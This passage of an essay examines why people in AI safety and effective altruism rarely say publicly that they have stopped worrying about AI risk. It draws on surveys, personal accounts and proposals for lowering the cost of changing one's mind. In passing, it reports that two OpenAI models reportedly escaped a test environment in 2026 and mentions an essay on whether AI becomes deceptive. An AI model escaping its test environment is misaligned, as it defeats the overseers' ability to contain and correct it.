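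University professors with permanent jobs may still have the least to lose from changing their minds in either direction, since their salaries don't depend on which view they hold. But universities pay much less than AI companies. According to Transformer, the average computer science PhD stipend is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff.

### Which change of mind costs most

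The table lists the likely pressures on a typical employee in each setting. The entries are inferences from a few cases and from who pays whom, because nobody has measured how much any of these pressures changes what people say.

| Setting | Costly change of mind | What the person could lose | Likely lean of public statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety non-profit | Deciding that catastrophe is unlikely | Grants, references, friends, sometimes housing | Towards more worry |
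| AI company | Deciding that the company should not build more powerful AI | Unvested shares and, at OpenAI before May 2024, vested equity too | Towards "dangerous, but we can manage it" |
| University | Formerly, deciding that extinction is a serious risk; now less clear | Reputation among colleagues; increasingly, students and funding for people who ignore safety | Formerly towards dismissal, now mixed |
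| Start-up that sells automation | Deciding that faster AI is dangerous | The founders' shares and investors' support | Towards optimism |

A journalist who interviews someone from a safety non-profit and someone from an automation start-up can't get a fair estimate of the danger by averaging their views. The two may be biased in opposite directions, but nobody knows by how much, and either could still be right.

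## What surveys show about hidden doubt

A person with doubts about AI risk has to guess how her colleagues would react to them, and she may guess wrong. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most members of a group misjudge what most of the others think. Researchers can look for it by asking people what they believe and what they think others believe, then comparing the answers.

AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports an attempt to do this in spring 2024, with about 125 alignment researchers and 250 effective altruists. AE Studio is a for-profit company that also does alignment research. The effective altruists surveyed spent more than five hours a week on a cause such as global health or animal welfare and did no technical alignment work. Several questions were about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most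 of the work people do.

| Question | Respondents' own view | Their guess about the community |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment researchers: will AGI arrive within five years? | Most didn't expect it | Most people expect it |
| Alignment researchers: do safety and capabilities work exclude each other? | Mostly no | Mostly yes |
| Effective altruists: how promising is work on AI risk, from 1 to 5? | 3.84 | 4.43 |
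| Effective altruists: should long-term causes be the movement's main focus? | About 25% agreed | Over 40% would agree |

In every row, people thought their community was closer to its reputation than it was. The alignment researchers also underestimated how hopeful their colleagues were about making real progress before AGI arrives. But they predicted quite accurately which lines of alignment research their colleagues favoured, so they weren't bad at guessing in general.

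The researchers' mistakes have little to do with whether AI is dangerous. Someone who expects AGI in ten years and thinks safety research can help capabilities without much harm may still expect a catastrophe. More than 60% of these researchers supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. The effective altruists' rating of AI risk comes closer to measuring doubt, though a person can think a danger is real and see little promise in working on it.

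### Who answered, and what they thought the questions meant

AE Studio recruited nearly all its respondents through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. One reader, who had given up on the survey partway through, suspected that most of those who finished were junior people with time to spare, and that people would be less candid with an unfamiliar company. AE Studio replied that the sample included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and the safety non-profit Redwood Research. About 80% of the alignment researchers had funding for their work, and about 75% had been doing it for more than a year. This is good evidence that the respondents weren't amateurs, but it doesn't show that they were candid. People who had quietly stopped reading the forums also wouldn't have seen the invitation.

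Another reader pointed out that many alignment researchers are also effective altruists, so leaving them out of the second survey would make the movement look less interested in AI than it is. AE Studio answered that its main results held up when it changed which respondents it counted. A rough calculation supports AE Studio's answer. Even if every effective altruist who works on alignment had rated AI risk 5 out of 5, they would have to make up about half the movement to raise the average from 3.84 to 4.43 ($0.49 \times 3.84 + 0.51 \times 5 \approx 4.43$), and that share seems far too high.

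The much larger EA Survey's organisers found the ratings surprising, because their own most engaged respondents put AI risk ahead of global poverty and animal welfare. They also disliked the word "promising", because respondents could apply it to every cause or might save it for small causes with room to grow. They had instead asked their own respondents how much of the movement's resources each cause should get.

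AE Studio conceded that the larger survey was the better guide to priorities. It also noted that its respondents' guesses about the community were closer to the larger survey's results than their own ratings were. AE Studio offered this as a defence of its data, but it can also weaken the finding. If the larger survey is right, the respondents may have judged the movement fairly well but been an unrepresentative sample of it. Both sides agreed that at least a significant minority of members thinks the movement has gone too far towards AI.

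AE Studio acknowledged that two respondents found the questions about capabilities research unclear. Asking what "the community as a whole" believes is also ambiguous. If 60 members out of 100 mildly agree with a statement, a respondent who knows this could reasonably answer "strongly agree" because she is sure about the majority. AE Studio suggested that future surveys let people predict the whole spread of answers. The ambiguity can make a real majority look bigger, but it shouldn't make a minority look like a majority, so it can't explain why researchers who mostly didn't expect AGI within five years thought that their colleagues did.

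### Wrong guesses without fear

Members of a group can misjudge each other's views even if nobody hides them. AE Studio suspects that the movement's funders mislead people by accident. The causes that received the most money matched respondents' guesses about each other's ratings better than the ratings themselves, so members may have mistaken the priorities of a few large donors for everyone's. People who expect AGI soon also have more reason to write about it than people who expect it in twenty years.

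Respondents were wrong about some harmless subjects too. The effective altruists thought their community valued high intelligence about 2.5 times as much as it did, and they underestimated how much it valued hard work and getting on with people. Praising teamwork doesn't put anyone's grant at risk, so people who get this wrong are probably judging the community by its reputation or its most vocal members. They could get its beliefs about AI wrong in the same way.

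AE Studio asked its respondents only what they believed and what they thought others believed. It didn't ask what they said in front of colleagues, so its results can't show whether they hid their views out of fear. Still, misjudging what others believe can keep someone quiet. A researcher who expects AGI in fifteen years, and thinks her colleagues expect it in four, may avoid the subject so as not to look naive, even though most of them agree with her.

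### Named experts, invited leaders and open polls

The interviews in *Big Picture AI Safety* found more dissent than the interviewer had expected, perhaps because many opinions in the field had been shared only in lunchtime conversations or not at all. Nine of the 17 experts thought the field had relied too much on abstract arguments, and four said its members don't think for themselves enough. Ole Jorgensen suspected that many people defer to others "when they don't even realize they're deferring". If he is right, some of the community's agreement comes from people unknowingly adopting others' views.

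Many of these experts criticised the field under their own names. Adam Gleave said of the community's record that "it quite possibly has been harmful for the world". People with an established position can evidently say such things and keep that position. Richard Ngo thought AI safety was too inclined to seek power, and one of his examples was that it favours people who are concerned about AI risk for jobs and grants. That is one insider's opinion, but if he is right, doubters have a harder time getting jobs and grants, which would affect newcomers more.

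In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security surveyed people with even more standing, those attending the meeting, and 59 agreed to share their answers publicly. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, with a range of 5% to 95%. Only 22% thought there was at least a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. On a scale from −2 to +2, the group leaned slightly towards spending less on the danger of AI systems taking over (−0.14), but 43 of the 59 wanted more effort to prevent people from using AI to seize power.

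One critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, pointed them to memos by prominent members, polled them, and then presented the results as what leaders in the field believe. The critic guessed that the group represented about 30% of the thinking on the subject. Another commenter wanted more of the leading critics of the consensus, including people close to MIRI, campaigners for a pause and academic machine-learning researchers. An organiser replied that some selection was fair for an event about existential risk. The organiser added that attendees' votes had decided which memos got attention, and that many attendees had probably answered the survey before reading any.

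The organiser's reply mostly deals with the memos, but the invitations matter much more for counting doubters, because someone who puts the danger at one in a thousand has little reason to attend such a meeting or be invited to one. No published answer was below 5%. The results also leave out anyone who refused to share their answers, and people with unusual opinions may have been more likely to refuse. The survey is good evidence of how much worried people disagree, but not of how many people have stopped worrying.

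Doubt is easy to find among experts outside the community. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 experts, mostly academics, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate the catastrophic risks of AI. But 77% said technical researchers should be concerned about such risks, so many respondents thought the danger both overstated and worth attention. On a 1-to-5 scale of agreement that the risks were overstated, academics averaged 3.27 and the ten safety researchers 1.57. Only about a tenth of the people Field wrote to replied, and ten safety researchers is a very small sample.

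The least worried experts in that survey knew the least about safety concepts, which Field takes as a reason to explain those concepts better. But people who find the danger implausible have less reason to study it, and those who study it and remain unconvinced probably don't become safety researchers. Concern and knowledge would therefore be correlated even if learning the arguments changed nobody's mind.

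In *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies*, Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward (2026) asked members of the Effective Altruism Forum to vote on disputed claims, because people they met had very different intuitions about where the alignment community stood. A month later their research group, CaML, ran a second round of claims that a panel of 15 alignment researchers had already voted on. One was that most current evidence of misaligned AI comes from models playing a role. One participant called that question meaningless. Another said his answers could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on how the organisers defined their terms, and a third changed an answer after learning what the organisers had meant.

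Vague wording can make people seem to disagree when they hold the same opinion, or hide a real disagreement. Most of the claims that drew comments also presupposed that advanced AI is important. Votes on them would reveal a dispute about the best way to make AI safe, but not whether some voters had stopped thinking AI was dangerous.

### A data scientist who feared the answer

None of these write-ups mentions a question about whether people had kept a doubt to themselves, or what they thought would happen if they voiced it, so the evidence has to come from personal accounts. *How I failed to form views on AI safety* (2022) is an unusually frank one, written by a data scientist with a master's degree and about five years' experience in machine learning. She also helped to run the effective altruism group in Finland.

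For several years she avoided deciding whether AI was dangerous. She told people first that she didn't know enough, then that she wasn't talented enough to help, and then that other threats to humanity seemed more likely. In 2021 she read two of the standard books, and later she joined an online course on AI safety. She noticed that she was taking part as "me but AI safety compatible", a version of herself who knew the slang and spoke of AI safety as something "we" should work on. After the meetings she felt relieved that the others hadn't noticed anything. Playing this character made it harder to work out her real opinion, because whatever she learned changed only the character's opinions.

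She eventually realised that she was afraid of concluding that AI risk didn't matter. If the movement she loved had got such a big question wrong, she would have to wonder what else it had got wrong, and she might have to leave. Whenever she met another member, she would have to either lie or risk never working with them. She also worried that her friends would think she didn't care about humanity's future. If she later changed her mind and wanted to work on AI safety, perhaps nobody would accept her.

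So she asked her friends. After a few hours of discussion, she learned that they would still be her friends and want her in the group if she decided AI safety wasn't important, unless she began actively working against it. They wouldn't be very surprised, because they thought a lot of people had fuzzy opinions. Their one condition is consistent with Barnett's case, in which founding a company drew more anger than his opinions had. When she published the essay, the designer of her course praised it and rewrote a passage she had criticised.

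She decided that the pressure had come mainly from her own expectations. That seems right about her friends, but the fear was real and helped keep her undecided for years. Her avoidance resembles what Toner's friend described. An anonymous survey would have recorded her only as unsure.

This is one person's account, and she had less at stake than many. She lived in Finland, had a job outside the field, and had met few professional safety researchers. Someone who asked their own landlord and grant-maker the same question might get a different answer, or get the same answer and not believe it. She thought friends outside the movement would probably stop taking her seriously if she became convinced, but that it would still be easier to stay involved if she were.

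Other people have found it easy to say they are less worried. *My AI vibes are shifting*, a forum post that took about half an hour to write, announced that its writer's estimate of the chance of doom had dropped from 5% to "like 1%". The writer still considered AI a very serious issue and offered to discuss the change in the comments. Someone who expected much trouble for saying this would probably have taken more care, though it may be easier to come down from 5% than from the estimates typical at the summit.

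### Perhaps the evidence moved

There may be few public recantations because few people have stopped worrying about AI risk. AI has improved faster than most skeptics expected, and someone who was worried in 2020 has since seen many reasons to worry more.

Matthews (2026), in *The AI people have been right a lot*, looks back on an effective altruism conference he attended as a journalist in 2015. He left afraid that a technology that didn't exist was distracting a movement able to help the world's poorest people, and he said so in Vox. Most of the effective altruists he knew thought the article was very bad, and the conflict made him sad. He now calls it extremely obvious that he was wrong. He had assumed that banks, insurers and mainstream computer scientists would be raising the alarm if the subject were important, but he has come to think those institutions are worse at predicting the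 future than he believed.

This is good evidence for the simple explanation, because in 2015 Matthews had no stake in worrying about AI and had publicly taken the other side. His later job at Coefficient Giving makes it somewhat weaker. He also changed his mind mainly about how much AI would matter and how soon, and he says his mistake was not a failure to share the others' exact view of the dangers.

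Some of the people who responded to him had changed their minds about as much. One had thought AI a "nothingburger" and a forecast of AGI by 2047 "ludicrously optimistic", but now believed that the AI safety community had been right about the technology. This person still doubted that the community had done much to make it safer, and admitted that they didn't want the blow to their ego of having been wrong for so long. Another had opposed 80,000 Hours' decision to focus on the long-term future and now thought that a lot of their own reasoning had been wrong.

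The evidence that AI will be powerful soon has clearly grown stronger, but the evidence about whether people can control it is more mixed. Two OpenAI models reportedly escaped from a test environment in 2026, while Mechanize's founders cite the growing obedience of language models up to late 2025. If members of the community follow the evidence, some of them should have become more impressed by AI and less afraid of it. A few of the summit's attendees may have done so, since the group leaned towards spending less on the risk of AI takeover. But almost all of that lean came from those who expected AGI later, and they may only have thought that other dangers were more neglected.

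Converts like Matthews are also easier to find than people who went the other way. He could publish his change of mind on a forum full of people glad to hear it. Changing evidence explains some of the shortage of recantations, and probably a good deal of it, but I can't put a reliable number on it.

### How to tell the explanations apart

Fear, misperception and changing evidence could each produce a community in which hardly anyone says they have stopped worrying. But the cause should affect what people say in private and what those who have left remember.

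| Explanation | Anonymous compared with named answers | Guesses about colleagues' worry | People who have left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of the consequences | More doubt in anonymous answers | Probably too high | Many remember hiding doubts |
| Misperception alone | Little difference | Too high | Many remember thinking they were the only one |
| Evidence that favours concern | Little difference | Roughly right | Most have become more worried, like those who stayed |

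To test the first column, a survey team could draw up a list of people who work in AI safety, promise anonymity to a random half, and tell the rest that it will publish their answers with their names. Everyone would estimate the chance of a catastrophe, say whether the field exaggerates the danger, and guess how many colleagues would agree. If 30% of the anonymous half and 20% of the named half said that the field exaggerates, the difference would be an estimate of how much doubt people hide when their names are attached. The team would also have to report how many people in each half refused to answer, because doubters might be more likely to refuse if they would be named. Field has already randomised part of a survey of AI experts, by giving each of them one of four short texts to read.

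A four-in-five chance of detecting a gap of that size would require about 290 people in each group. If the 125 alignment researchers in AE Studio's sample were split into two groups, the gap would have to reach about 15 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance.

Respondents might not believe the promise, since in a small field a job title and a city can be enough to identify someone. The team could then ask the question in a way that hides individual answers. Half the respondents would see four harmless statements, and the other half would see the same four plus "The AI safety community exaggerates the danger". Everyone would report only how many statements they agreed with. If the averages were 2.1 and 2.4, about 30% of respondents would agree with the extra statement, but even the survey team couldn't tell which ones. This estimate would be much noisier, so the survey would need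 an even larger sample.

Neither version would reach people who have left the field. To include them, researchers could list everyone who entered a training programme such as MATS in a particular year and contact them all five years later. Starting from the list of entrants avoids the recruiting problem in the interviews with former Jehovah's Witnesses. Interviewers from outside the community would ask when each person's worry had risen or fallen, whom they had told, and what happened next.

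The order of events would matter most. If someone stopped worrying, kept quiet for two years and then took a job at a hospital, that would show hidden doubt, but it would not if she took the job for the salary and found a year later that she no longer thought much about AI. To distinguish these cases without relying on memory, researchers would have to ask people about their beliefs when they join and every year afterward, before anyone knows who will leave.

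## Ways to make a change of mind cheaper

People in AI safety and effective altruism have suggested measures that might make it easier to change one's mind, from private thought exercises to new grant agreements. Nobody seems to have tested them in a controlled study, so the evidence consists of arguments, personal accounts and the results of two essay contests.

### What a doubter can do alone

Yudkowsky's *Leave a Line of Retreat* (2008) addresses the fear of finding out that one is wrong. At a rationalist gathering, he met a woman who believed in souls. He advised her to imagine a world without them, and how she would live in it, before weighing the evidence. Similarly, he writes, a worker who expects layoffs can more fairly judge her chances of keeping the job once she has calculated how long her savings would last and checked the job market.

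A researcher whose grant pays her to study deceptive AI could do the same. For one evening she would assume that a catastrophe is very unlikely and list what she would fall back on: eight months of savings, two medical software firms that are hiring, and her sister's spare room. The list won't reduce her losses unless it prompts her to save more, but it may stop her from avoiding the question because of losses she has never added up.

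Yudkowsky offers picturing another reality as preparation for weighing arguments. One reader objected in a later LessWrong discussion that it isn't a good argument and would work only temporarily, on people who had no real reasons for their belief, but this mostly misses its purpose. A better objection is that picturing a pleasant world may bias the doubter. Yudkowsky expects imagining a feared world to do no harm, but some of the worlds a doubter imagines are very pleasant. An engineer who spends an evening picturing life on an AI company's salary may return to the evidence less impartial than before.

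People can also misjudge how their friends would react. The Finnish data scientist learned more from a few hours of asking her friends than from years of worrying.

In *Leaning into EA Disillusionment*, Toner advises members to keep friends, hobbies and professional contacts outside effective altruism, and to find new ones if they have just moved. These ties would make the losses smaller for someone who left, and Toner thinks they also help people who stay to think independently. The interviews with former Witnesses and former members of Finnish groups give her advice some support, since people with outside ties often coped better.

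Toner also tells members to lean into their doubts, which one commenter thought risky. The commenter had become disillusioned with social justice groups, then effective altruism, then academic economics, and concluded that much of the problem was personal. They still followed the advice about outside friends, which had helped them notice that they became disillusioned wherever they went.

Outside ties take time, which is a serious drawback for someone who thinks catastrophe may be a few years away. They may also weaken the community slightly, because members who spend their evenings elsewhere do less for one another, as Iannaccone's model would predict.

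A break is a more drastic way to get distance. One effective altruist took eight months off in 2018 to look for a job. They handed over their local group work, donated their whole budget for the year in February, blocked the 80,000 Hours website and set no return date. They came back soon after signing a new contract, and thought they had probably done more good than if they had stayed involved. LotteG's *There and back again* (2024) describes a longer absence. LotteG discovered the movement as a physics student in 2016, had cut nearly all ties by the following summer, and several years later had a job in it.

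Both returned, so their cases don't show how often a break becomes permanent. Neither seems to have left because of doubts about AI. Another member warned that returning is harder than it sounds, because people feel out of touch and awkward about reappearing, and may have moved or changed jobs. A researcher who took eight months off from AI safety would also have a lot to catch up on, because the field changes so fast.

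### Permission to leave

Julia Wise, a community liaison at the Centre for Effective Altruism, published a post telling members who had felt exhaustion and despair for a while that they should seriously consider leaving the movement. She suggested that anyone unsure whether they were unhappy enough to leave might take three months off first.

A commenter who had sometimes wanted to leave asked what it meant to say that leaving was "okay". They thought Wise probably wouldn't hate anyone for leaving, but that it was probably false to promise that nobody would resent it. Wise agreed that some of the post had been muddled and clarified it. She wrote that she personally wouldn't dislike people for leaving, that she gave permission to anyone who would find it a relief, and that she expected the community to be healthier if people who were having a terrible time moved away.

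One person can't honestly promise more than that. A doubter may care more about what her housemate and the person who reads her grant applications will think, and Wise can't speak for them. Still, a community liaison who says this in public makes it a little harder for others to treat leaving as a disgrace.

Another commenter supported letting people leave, but didn't want the community to justify this by denying that helping others more is morally better. Someone who thinks AI may kill everybody can't sincerely tell a talented colleague that her departure makes no difference. This objection applies to people who leave exhausted and still worried, but a person who no longer expects a catastrophe isn't neglecting a duty, given what she believes. Friends who think she is mistaken don't have to think she is selfish.

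### Polls and prizes for people who stay

Anonymous polls make it easier to express a doubt without leaving the community concerned about AI risk. In 2017 the philosopher Toby Ord and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute each drew a curve showing how likely they thought AGI was to arrive by any given year, without seeing one another's answers. The eight median dates were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The median of these was 2034, but the latest was 55 years after the earliest.

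Ord gave these dates, without attaching names, in reply to Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025). Yudkowsky had accused effective altruists at Oxford, among others, of expecting AGI much too late. The figures let Ord rely on more than his own memory. This suggests that a community should publish such polls promptly, so that members can correct their guesses about one another's views.

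In the invented group where speaking costs 10 and all 30 doubters stay silent, a published poll could lower that cost, as the first few speakers would. If learning that 30% of members have doubts makes listeners a little less hostile and the cost drops to 9, the three boldest doubters speak and the rest follow. A poll might also find that doubt is rare, which would give the few doubters accurate information but leave them feeling more alone.

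One reason to pay skeptics to write is that polls don't show why people doubt. The 2022 effective altruism criticism contest awarded $120,000 to 31 of 341 entries. In *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest*, Zvi Mowshowitz complained that the organisers wanted criticism of the movement's tactics but not its assumptions. He listed 21 of these assumptions, including utilitarianism and the importance of existential risk. He thought the request for constructive entries, for example, discouraged people who can see a problem but not a solution.

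One member counted only four winners that seemed likely to make a supporter think less of the movement. But Mowshowitz's own complaint and Toner's essay each won $1,000, so the judges were willing to reward some criticism of this kind. *What I learned from the criticism contest*, by a judge who read 170 entries, reports dozens of new points but says that most people made the same points, some dating back to 2011. The judge couldn't tell whether critics hadn't read earlier work or the movement hadn't responded to it.

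Another contest dealt directly with AI risk. According to Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, the funder now called Coefficient Giving received 135 submissions and gave six of them between $25,000 and $50,000 each. One winner argued that AI systems are less than 1% likely to become deceptive by default, and another that evolution gives no reason to expect a sudden jump in AI abilities that leaves safety behind. The judges sometimes rewarded a clear argument even when they rejected its conclusion, so the funder could pay a skeptic for arguing against its main reason for spending money on AI safety.

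The prize money averaged about $1,700 per submission, which is no substitute for a salary. It also isn't clear how much the essays achieved. In the forum discussion of the results, Schukraft said he wouldn't interpret the essays as having moved the judges' views "a ton". One reader was upset because the prizes made it look as if the funder was becoming less worried just as the problem was becoming urgent. The reader asked the judges to state their current views with the announcement, which would be a sensible addition to any such contest.

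Yudkowsky's criticism of the same funder suggests a stricter test, which is whether any dissenters have been able to direct substantial amounts of money. He wasn't impressed that the funder tolerated internal disagreement or that dissenters still got invited to parties. His complaint was that people *more* worried than the funder lacked this power, but a skeptic could ask the same question. Long-term funding goes further towards meeting his test than prizes do, because an organisation with three years' funding can publish an unwelcome result and still pay its staff. The funder had already recommended $6.3 million over three years for the Forecasting Research Institute when it gave the institute a separate $75,000 prize for what the funder considered the best recent challenge to its own view of AI.

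### Friends, landlords and managers

Communities could also make it less likely that people lose their job, home and friends all at once. Managers could avoid being landlords to their staff, group houses could let people stay after they leave the field, and funders could have someone other than the programme officer assess applications from that officer's housemates. A researcher who quarrelled with her director would then still have a home and most of her friends. The evidence that this would help is indirect. People at Leverage relied on one organisation for nearly everything, and some who left found themselves helpless.

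*You can just leave EA* makes a similar point about friendship. Its author, a former Rethink Priorities employee who left the movement to campaign for a pause in AI development, writes that friends who won't stay friends with someone who drops the label "aren't good friends". The author found money a harder problem, because trying to please the movement's largest funder had been a huge concern at work and had affected how clearly they could think.

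Completely separating work from housing and friendship would be impractical, since people in every field befriend their colleagues and shared houses are cheap. Rules about leases and grant decisions would address the worst overlaps and leave people free to choose their friends.

### Written terms in place of unstated loyalty

The quarrel over Mechanize was partly about whether Barnett owed anything to earlier funders. As far as he knew, their grant terms didn't mention slowing AI. A written agreement could have settled some of this before he took the money.

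Rules for former officials offer a model because they are specific and they expire. A forecasting group might agree with its staff that:

- they will never use information that people gave them in confidence;
- for a year after leaving, they won't sell products based on the group's unpublished benchmarks;
- they may hold and publish any opinion about AI risk, and take any other job.

Putting obligations in writing would make it easier for honest people to leave, because they could show that they had kept their promises. It wouldn't stop all resentment. One commenter, who would have acquitted Barnett, thought an obligation to a funder could exist without being written down, and people can still disapprove of a legal career move. Some restrictions also aren't enforceable. California, where much of the field works, voids most agreements not to compete with a former employer, though it lets employers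 protect confidential information.

Written rules can also make it harder to change one's mind, as OpenAI's did when it asked departing employees to promise silence. Terms that make it easier would have to place no limits on speech and be clear before anyone accepts the job.

### Hiring for "value alignment"

After the Mechanize launch, one forum member proposed almost the opposite, that such organisations be more careful about whom they hire. The member argued that people keep the skills and standing they gain from a job after they leave, so an employer should ask whether it wants them to have that power. The member would still have hired someone with very different views who was diligent, honest, wise and responsible, but thought shared values mattered for other candidates.

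Another member replied that an organisation can't forecast well if it hires only people who are committed to the belief that AGI is near and won't change their minds when they see new evidence. Its forecasts would just repeat the opinions it had hired for. The proposer denied having suggested hiring this way. A third member added that people can think AGI is far off, or the risk low, and still not want to speed up AI, because even a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe is very bad.

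The proposer then posted an answer by ChatGPT and said they fully endorsed it. The answer recommended hiring people with varied beliefs while keeping strict norms, and possibly contracts, against actions such as founding a company that speeds up AI. The critic thought such contracts would be onerous and probably illegal. They also argued that a social norm strong enough to prevent such companies would drive away nonconformists.

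How many people a norm drives away depends on how much it forbids and how strictly members enforce it. Suppose a forecasting group with no rules would attract ten skeptics, who put the chance of catastrophe at 2%, and ten worried people, who put it at 20%. The table shows what might happen if different rules deterred some of them.

| Rule | Skeptics who apply | Worried people who apply | Average estimate |
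|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 11.0% |
| Keep confidences, plus a one-year limit on selling the group's unpublished work | 9 | 10 | 11.5% |
| Never found a company that speeds up AI | 4 | 9 | 14.5% |

A lifetime ban would probably put off more skeptics than worried people, because worried people rarely plan to start such companies. With the invented numbers used here, the group's average estimate would then rise by 3.5 percentage points without new evidence. Screening directly for belief would distort the average further. The narrower rule protects the group's secrets and distorts its forecasts much less, although it wouldn't prevent another company like Mechanize.

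### Why some exit cost is worth keeping

If members could leave without losing anything, they would have less reason to trust one another. An engineer at an AI company might risk telling a researcher at a non-profit how her company's safety tests fail, partly because he would lose his reputation, his references and some of his friends if he sold the information to a competitor. Donors rely on a similar deterrent when they pay for several years of work in advance. Even the campaigner who advised people to leave effective altruism wrote that accepting its money "creates a bond", for which the recipient has to take responsibility.

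But this kind of trust only requires a penalty for breaking promises. The researcher can conclude that AI won't cause a catastrophe and still keep the engineer's secret. If his friends drop him for that conclusion, they make it harder to follow the evidence and do nothing to protect her secret.

A person's beliefs are harder to separate from her place in a group when they affect what she will do. Suppose a safety group discovers a method that would also make AI systems much more powerful, and keeps it secret. A member who no longer thinks powerful AI is dangerous has less reason to keep the secret, and her colleagues may reasonably stop sharing such results with her. She could lose some interesting work as a result, but she needn't lose the room she rents, her other duties or a fair reference.

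Most of the proposals withstand the objection that some promises should be hard to break. Thought exercises, leases that don't depend on a job, outside friends, anonymous polls and prizes for skeptics don't release anyone from a promise. Breaks are acceptable if people hand over their work first, and so is permission to leave if it doesn't extend to breaking confidences. Written terms apply the objection by stating which promises should remain hard to break. Hiring for value alignment is still defensible as a check on honesty and discretion, but not as a test of what a forecaster believes about AI.

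Making it easier to leave may also lead doubters to go sooner and take their arguments with them, a drawback unrelated to trust. A community that does this therefore has more reason to run polls and pay critics, so that it hears from doubters before they go.
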